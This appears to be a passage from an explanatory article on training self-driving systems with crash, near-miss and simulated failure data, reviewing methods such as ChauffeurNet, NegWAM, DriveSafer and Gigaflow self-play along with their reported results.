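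A similar error arises when footage of crashes and footage of safe driving come from different cameras. If all the crashes are dashcam videos and all the safe clips come from research cars, a model can tell them apart by picture quality without learning anything about danger. Taking the safe clips from the crash videos avoids this, but those clips show the moments before a crash, when the driver may already have been speeding.

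The real crash rate also has to match the place and the unit of time. One crash per 10,000 four-second clips is far more frequent than one per 10,000 journeys, and a robotaxi in a city centre faces different risks from a car on a motorway. Because the correction multiplies the odds by this rate, a tenfold error in the rate produces a tenfold error in any small corrected risk.

A model must be extremely accurate when it gives high-probability warnings, because small differences between them become large after correction. A 99% warning becomes a 1% risk, while a 99.99% warning becomes a 50% risk. To check that the 99.99% figure is right, a developer would need tens of thousands of such warnings, since only one in 10,000 should be false in a test set with the same mix of examples as the training data.

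A world model such as the one in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* produces video instead of a probability, so there is no single number to correct. About 40% of the model's separate training clips showed crashes. A developer could generate many videos from the same starting point, count how many show collisions and correct the resulting share, but at 23 seconds per video this would be slow.

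The most dangerous gap in the data may be a lack of near misses among the safe cases. Suppose a car comes within one second of hitting another in 90% of crashes and in 1% of safe cases on the road. Such an approach is then 90 times as common in crashes as in safe cases, so the true risk of a crash is about 0.9%. If the developer takes the safe cases from very calm driving, where only 0.01% contain such an approach, it appears 9,000 times as common in crashes. The corrected risk is then 47%, more than 50 times too high.

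A model trained on crashes but not near misses would make the opposite mistake to Vista and GEM, and might brake hard for conflicts that other drivers would easily resolve. To avoid both errors, a developer needs training data that includes near misses as often as they really occur, labeled as having ended safely. Fleets and naturalistic driving studies can supply near misses in that proportion because they also record uneventful drives.

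## The case for creating the failures in simulation

A recorded crash shows one action and one outcome. If a driver braked too late and hit a van, the recording doesn't show whether braking half a second earlier or steering left would have prevented the crash. In a simulator, a developer can replay the moments before the crash with many different actions and record each outcome.

There are also too few recorded crashes. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) attribute this problem to the combination of rare events and very many variables. Suppose a crash depends on five variables, such as the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, the road surface and the moment the driver looks up, and each has ten possible values. That makes 100,000 combinations. Even if no two were alike, the 6,194 crash clips in the neutral world model's training data could cover only about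 6% of them.

Real crashes also mostly result from human mistakes, whereas in a simulator developers can record the mistakes the policy itself makes. Supporters of this approach therefore use recordings of good drivers to teach the policy how to drive, and simulated failures to teach it what to avoid. If this works, a developer can filter drivers strictly and still have plenty of dangerous situations to train on.

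### ChauffeurNet

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at Waymo, developed an early version of this combination in *ChauffeurNet*. They trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, which comes to 26 million examples at five a second, though the paper also gives the number as 30 million. When the network learned only by imitation, it got stuck behind a parked car in a narrow street or hit it, although there was room to pass.

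ChauffeurNet's input is a drawing of the scene from above instead of raw camera images. The drawing is 80 metres on each side and shows other road users as boxes. The output is the car's path for the next two seconds. Using a drawing makes mistakes easy to create, because a program can move the car in it without producing a new photograph.

The team took a recorded path, kept its start and end, and moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction. They turned the car by up to 60 degrees at that point, then fitted a smooth curve, so that the car veered off its path and returned. They rejected curves that were too sharp to drive but kept those on which the car hit another road user or left the road. These altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones in training, to keep the network from learning to veer.

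Copying a path that hits something would teach the network to crash, so the team added a collision loss. For one future moment, it is

collision loss = (1/*N*) × Σ *B*(*x*,*y*) × *O*(*x*,*y*)

Here *B* is the network's predicted probability that its own car will cover a given pixel, *O* is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere, and *N* is the number of pixels. The loss is zero if the predicted path stays clear of all other road users. A similar loss penalizes leaving the road. If the network had trained only on unaltered recordings, the collision loss would soon have had almost no effect, because a network that copies collision-free driving rarely predicts a collision on those recordings.

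The full loss is

loss = *w*₁ × (sum of imitation losses) + *w*₂ × (sum of environment losses)

The imitation losses measure how far the network's output is from the example. The environment losses include penalties for collisions and leaving the road. If an altered path hits a parked car, the imitation losses train the network to copy the collision, while the collision loss penalizes it. The team tried weakening imitation in two ways. One was to set *w*₁, the weight on the imitation losses, to 0.5 throughout. The other, *imitation dropout*, sets *w*₁ to 0 or 1 at random for each example. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average weight is the same under both methods, but with dropout half the examples train the network on the environment losses alone.

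Bansal and colleagues tested five versions in a closed-loop simulator, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Version | Hit the parked car | Recovered from an off-course start |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half the time | Never |
| With altered paths | About half the time | At least half the time |
| With altered paths and environment losses | About half the time | At least half the time |
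| The same, with imitation at half weight | About half the time | Always |
| The same, with imitation dropout | 10% of the time | Always |

Training on altered paths taught the network to return to its lane but didn't stop it from hitting the parked car. Only the version with imitation dropout usually avoided the car. That version wasn't the best at handling a slow car ahead, though. It twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

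The network trained only by imitation drove much worse than the final version, but it predicted the experts' paths more accurately. A test on recordings would therefore have ranked it higher.

Waymo also ran the final version on a real car, which handled stop signs and turns as it had in simulation. Bansal and colleagues offer videos as evidence but don't give the distance driven or the number of interventions. They acknowledge that the network was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. They did not use reinforcement learning because it requires accurate models of how other road users behave, as Waymo (2018) explained on its blog.

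### Adding reinforcement learning

Another team with members from Waymo later added reinforcement learning and sidestepped the problem by having other road users replay their recorded movements. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their policy learned from the recordings and also drove in simulation, where it experienced the consequences of its own mistakes. Training maximises

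E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ,*a*ₜ)] + λ E[log π(*a*|*s*)]

The first term is the expected total reward when the policy drives, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second, weighted by λ, is the usual imitation objective, which increases the probability that the policy gives to the recorded driver's actions. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recorded drivers encountered, but in other situations it has to rely mainly on the reward.

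The reward only covers safety. If *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, the collision part is

*R* = min(*d* − 1, 0)

The policy loses no points while the car stays at least a metre away, and 0.6 points at each time step if the car is 0.4 metres away. A second part penalizes driving within a metre of the road's edge, rising to 2 points when the car is a metre past the edge. The reward has no term for progress, comfort or courtesy, so the policy has to learn those from the recordings. A policy trained by reinforcement learning alone swerved more and accelerated abruptly.

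The team graded difficulty with a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in a segment. They trained it on segments labelled by people, 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative. They then scored 4 million other segments and treated the top 1% as the hardest. A segment can therefore count as difficult because it exposes a weakness in that planner, even if the human driver had no trouble.

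On the hardest segments, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than imitation alone. It improved on reinforcement learning alone by about 40%.

All the methods did best when they trained on the hardest 10% of segments. With only the hardest 1%, imitation did much worse, while the combined method still worked well. Lu and colleagues explain that imitation needs a lot of data to infer what good driving is. A reward supplies part of that information directly, so it may reduce the amount of human driving data a developer needs. But finding the hardest 1% still required searching millions of segments.

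The replayed traffic can again cause collisions that real drivers would have avoided, but the imitation term limits this by keeping the policy fairly close to what the recorded driver did.

### Failures close to good driving

ChauffeurNet's random changes produce many harmless paths. Newer methods look for small changes that matter, because these show where safe driving ends.

In *Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest change to a scene that would make the expert act differently. If the expert stops behind a stationary car, for example, it may drive on when that car is moving instead. Training on both versions teaches the network that the stationary car was the reason for stopping. The expert was a rule-based program in the CARLA simulator, so it could label the altered scenes automatically, whereas a human expert would have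 to drive or judge each one.

The resulting network had a driving score of 84.2%, about 15 points above the previous best system in the comparison. Samadi and colleagues further trained an existing network, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NegWAM, a method that creates failures by changing the car's path within an existing scene. For each training scene, NegWAM compares the expert's path with about 16,000 stock paths. It keeps those that are on average less than a metre from the expert's and scores them with the NAVSIM benchmark's scoring program. Paths that score zero, for instance because they cause a collision, become negative examples, unless they are within 0.3 metres of the expert's path. About 86% of the training scenes had at least one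 negative example.

A repulsion loss then pushes the network's predicted path away from each failure:

loss = max(0.9*a* − *d*, 0)

Here *a* is the distance between the failed path and the expert's, and *d* is the distance between the failed path and the network's. If the failed path is 0.80 metres from the expert's and 0.30 metres from the network's, the loss is 0.42. If the network predicts the expert's path, *d* equals *a* and the loss is zero, so the penalty never pushes the network's path away from the expert's. The network also learns to tell from the scene which paths are suitable.

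Some real crashes result from bad luck rather than a bad decision, which makes them difficult to use as negative examples. Creating the failures in simulation avoids this problem. In NegWAM, the expert's path and the failed path face exactly the same traffic, so the difference in outcome comes from the choice of path.

NegWAM's gains are modest. It scored 40.4 on NAVSIM's hard scenes, against about 38.8 for the best comparable model, and 93.3 against 92.9 on NAVSIM's standard test. In a separate closed-loop test, it scored 30.6 and a similar model scored 27.2. Zhang and colleagues criticise training in simulators as costly and unrealistic, and training on rule-based scores as biased by the rules. But their method uses a rule-based score to define failure, and that score also relies on replayed traffic.

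*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) penalizes the network's own predictions instead of preparing failed paths in advance. It adds losses to DiffusionDrive for leaving the road, getting too close to other road users and moving jerkily. While driving, DriveSafer also generates slight variations on the planned path, such as a 5% change in speed or a sideways shift of less than a metre, and selects the safest.

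In 12,146 NAVSIM test scenes, DriveSafer reduced catastrophic failures (collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction) by 48%, from 653 to 340. Nearly all the improvement seems to come from staying on the road. The number of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 448 to 154, while the score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. Sural and Rajkumar partly credit the safeguard's use of a map. Their results are therefore weak evidence that penalizing collisions in training teaches a network to avoid other vehicles.

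### Scenes that target a planner's weaknesses

When SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive crashed, they had usually detected the vehicle they hit. Seyam and colleagues therefore retrained only the planning part of each network, using emergencies that a program had designed to exploit that network's weaknesses.

The researchers first copied the planning part and connected it to a small network that supplies the positions of road users instead of camera images. This saves a lot of computing, because producing the video for one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. A program then adjusts the steering and acceleration of one nearby vehicle so that it heads for the position the copied planner has planned for its own car. The program searches for attacks with different timings and angles because it would otherwise tend to find the same failure repeatedly.

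A second program calculates an escape path for the car. After a one-second reaction delay, the car has to clear the attacking vehicle by 4 metres, stay on the road and avoid everyone else. The program discards the 15% of attacks for which it finds no escape. A video generator then produces camera images for the remaining attacks, and the planner learns to take the escape path. The method generates recovery data for situations that the planner would probably handle badly.

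Training each planner on 50 of these scenes, mixed with ordinary recordings, cut SparseDrive's crash rate in simulated conflicts from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training on 50 scenes of recovery from a disturbed path cut each rate by less than 5 percentage points.

The scenes worked best for the planner they targeted. DiffusionDrive's crash rate fell by 18.3 points when it was trained on its own scenes, but by only 6.7 when it was trained on scenes generated for SparseDrive. Recordings of human crashes don't target any particular planner, so they may be less useful per scene than generated ones. A developer would presumably have to generate new scenes as the planner changes, because training removes some weaknesses and may create others.

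### The Michigan near-miss study

When developers retrain a system to fix one failure, another appears. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, calls this the "seesaw problem" in Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. In a 2026 *Nature Communications* study, his team recommends training on near misses as well as crashes. A near miss shows how a vehicle got through a dangerous situation, and Liu says near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated tests.

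The university reports a 90% improvement in "safety performance" from a test at Mcity, though a photo caption gives the figure as "up to 90%". Neither the university nor a second account, the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, defines the term, which could refer to crashes per kilometre, failed test scenarios or a combined score. The baseline is also unclear. To show the value of near misses, the team would have to compare the same system trained on crashes alone and on crashes and near misses together. Without the measure, the baseline and the number of test runs, the 90% can't be compared with Lu and colleagues' 38% or DriveSafer's 48%.

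### Learning without human drivers

In self-play, copies of a policy share a simulated world and learn from their encounters with each other, so training needs no recordings of human drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow over 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, at under $5 per million km.

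Each simulated world contains up to 150 road users. Gigaflow rewards them for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes, and penalises them for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. It varies these rewards and penalties, so some road users are cautious, others often run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Each receives only its own settings, so the policy has to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers.

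As the policy improves, most of its driving becomes routine, so Gigaflow discards up to 80% of the data and keeps the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. These include many of the failures that an outcome filter would remove.

The policy outperformed the best specialised systems on three simulated benchmarks without training on any human driving. On one, Waymax, it collided 187 times in 44,097 scenes from real traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault, though they were assessing their own system. They also report more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, but the other drivers in that test were copies of the same policy.

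If these results carry over to real roads, a policy can learn to control a car and avoid collisions without expert drivers or a fleet. Developers would no longer have to choose drivers for this purpose, but they would have to define good driving in the reward. Mistakes in the reward can be as harmful as copying a bad driver.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen had this problem when they tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results on a map of Tartu, Estonia (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026). Their simulator penalized crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the policy had driven around the line through the oncoming lane.

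The Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30 on tests in CARLA, where Gigaflow's scored between 92 and 99. The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on far less driving, 57 years for one and 630 for the other, so their scores don't refute the Apple results. The network trained on 57 years of driving collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's, and lost points largely by breaking traffic rules and leaving the planned route.

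The policy also had difficulty cooperating with other drivers. Sometimes it pulled out to pass a car and met oncoming traffic, and both vehicles stopped and neither gave way. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Its method rewards the policy for resembling a model of human driving.

With that reward, developers again have to choose which human drivers to use. They could filter the recordings that shape the policy by driver and build the simulated traffic from unfiltered fleet data, because the policy will meet careless drivers on the road.

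### Are the simulated failures realistic?

A policy can learn the wrong lesson if simulated road users don't behave like real ones. It may learn to pull out in front of oncoming drivers if they always brake in time in the simulator, or to wait for gaps far longer than it needs if they never brake. The danger is greater when the simulator was trained on recordings without crashes, because such models tend to predict that encounters will end safely.

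The simulator's physics can also be wrong. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow uses the same simplified vehicle model to move all road users, including pedestrians. SHRED's own self-play method models the motion of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists differently. Sisask and colleagues' policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team varied the cars' response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training. A policy that struggles to transfer from one simulator to another may well struggle to transfer to a real car.

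Defenders of simulation can reply that it doesn't need a learned model to determine how a dangerous approach ends. ChauffeurNet's collision loss only checks whether boxes overlap. Seyam and colleagues use equations of motion to calculate the attacking vehicle's movements. Their video generator was trained only on nuScenes, but it draws movements already calculated by another program. The car escapes with 4 metres to spare, so the generator never has to draw an impact, though it could still draw an unusual approach badly.

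Developers can also compare a simulator with real crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* does this for NeuralNDE, a simulation of traffic at a roundabout. NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout, and the types and severity of the crashes matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. But police reports miss many minor crashes, so a simulator that matches them may still produce too few crashes. The match also doesn't show how drivers would respond to an unusual manoeuvre by a self-driving car.

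There is little evidence from real vehicles. ChauffeurNet drove a real car in 2018, and the Michigan team reports a test at Mcity, but neither has a published crash or intervention rate that would show how much the generated failures helped. The policies from *Learning to Drive from a World Model* run in driver-assistance products, so training in a learned simulator can transfer to the road, at least with a person supervising. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy only in simulation. Sisask and colleagues plan to put theirs on a real car in Tartu, and Sural and Rajkumar also plan to put DriveSafer on a real car.

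A developer who simulates all the failures used for training still needs some real crashes to check the simulator, along with a record of how much safe driving took place on the same roads. But about 100 crashes are enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 10%, far fewer than the thousands of crash clips in the neutral world model's training data.
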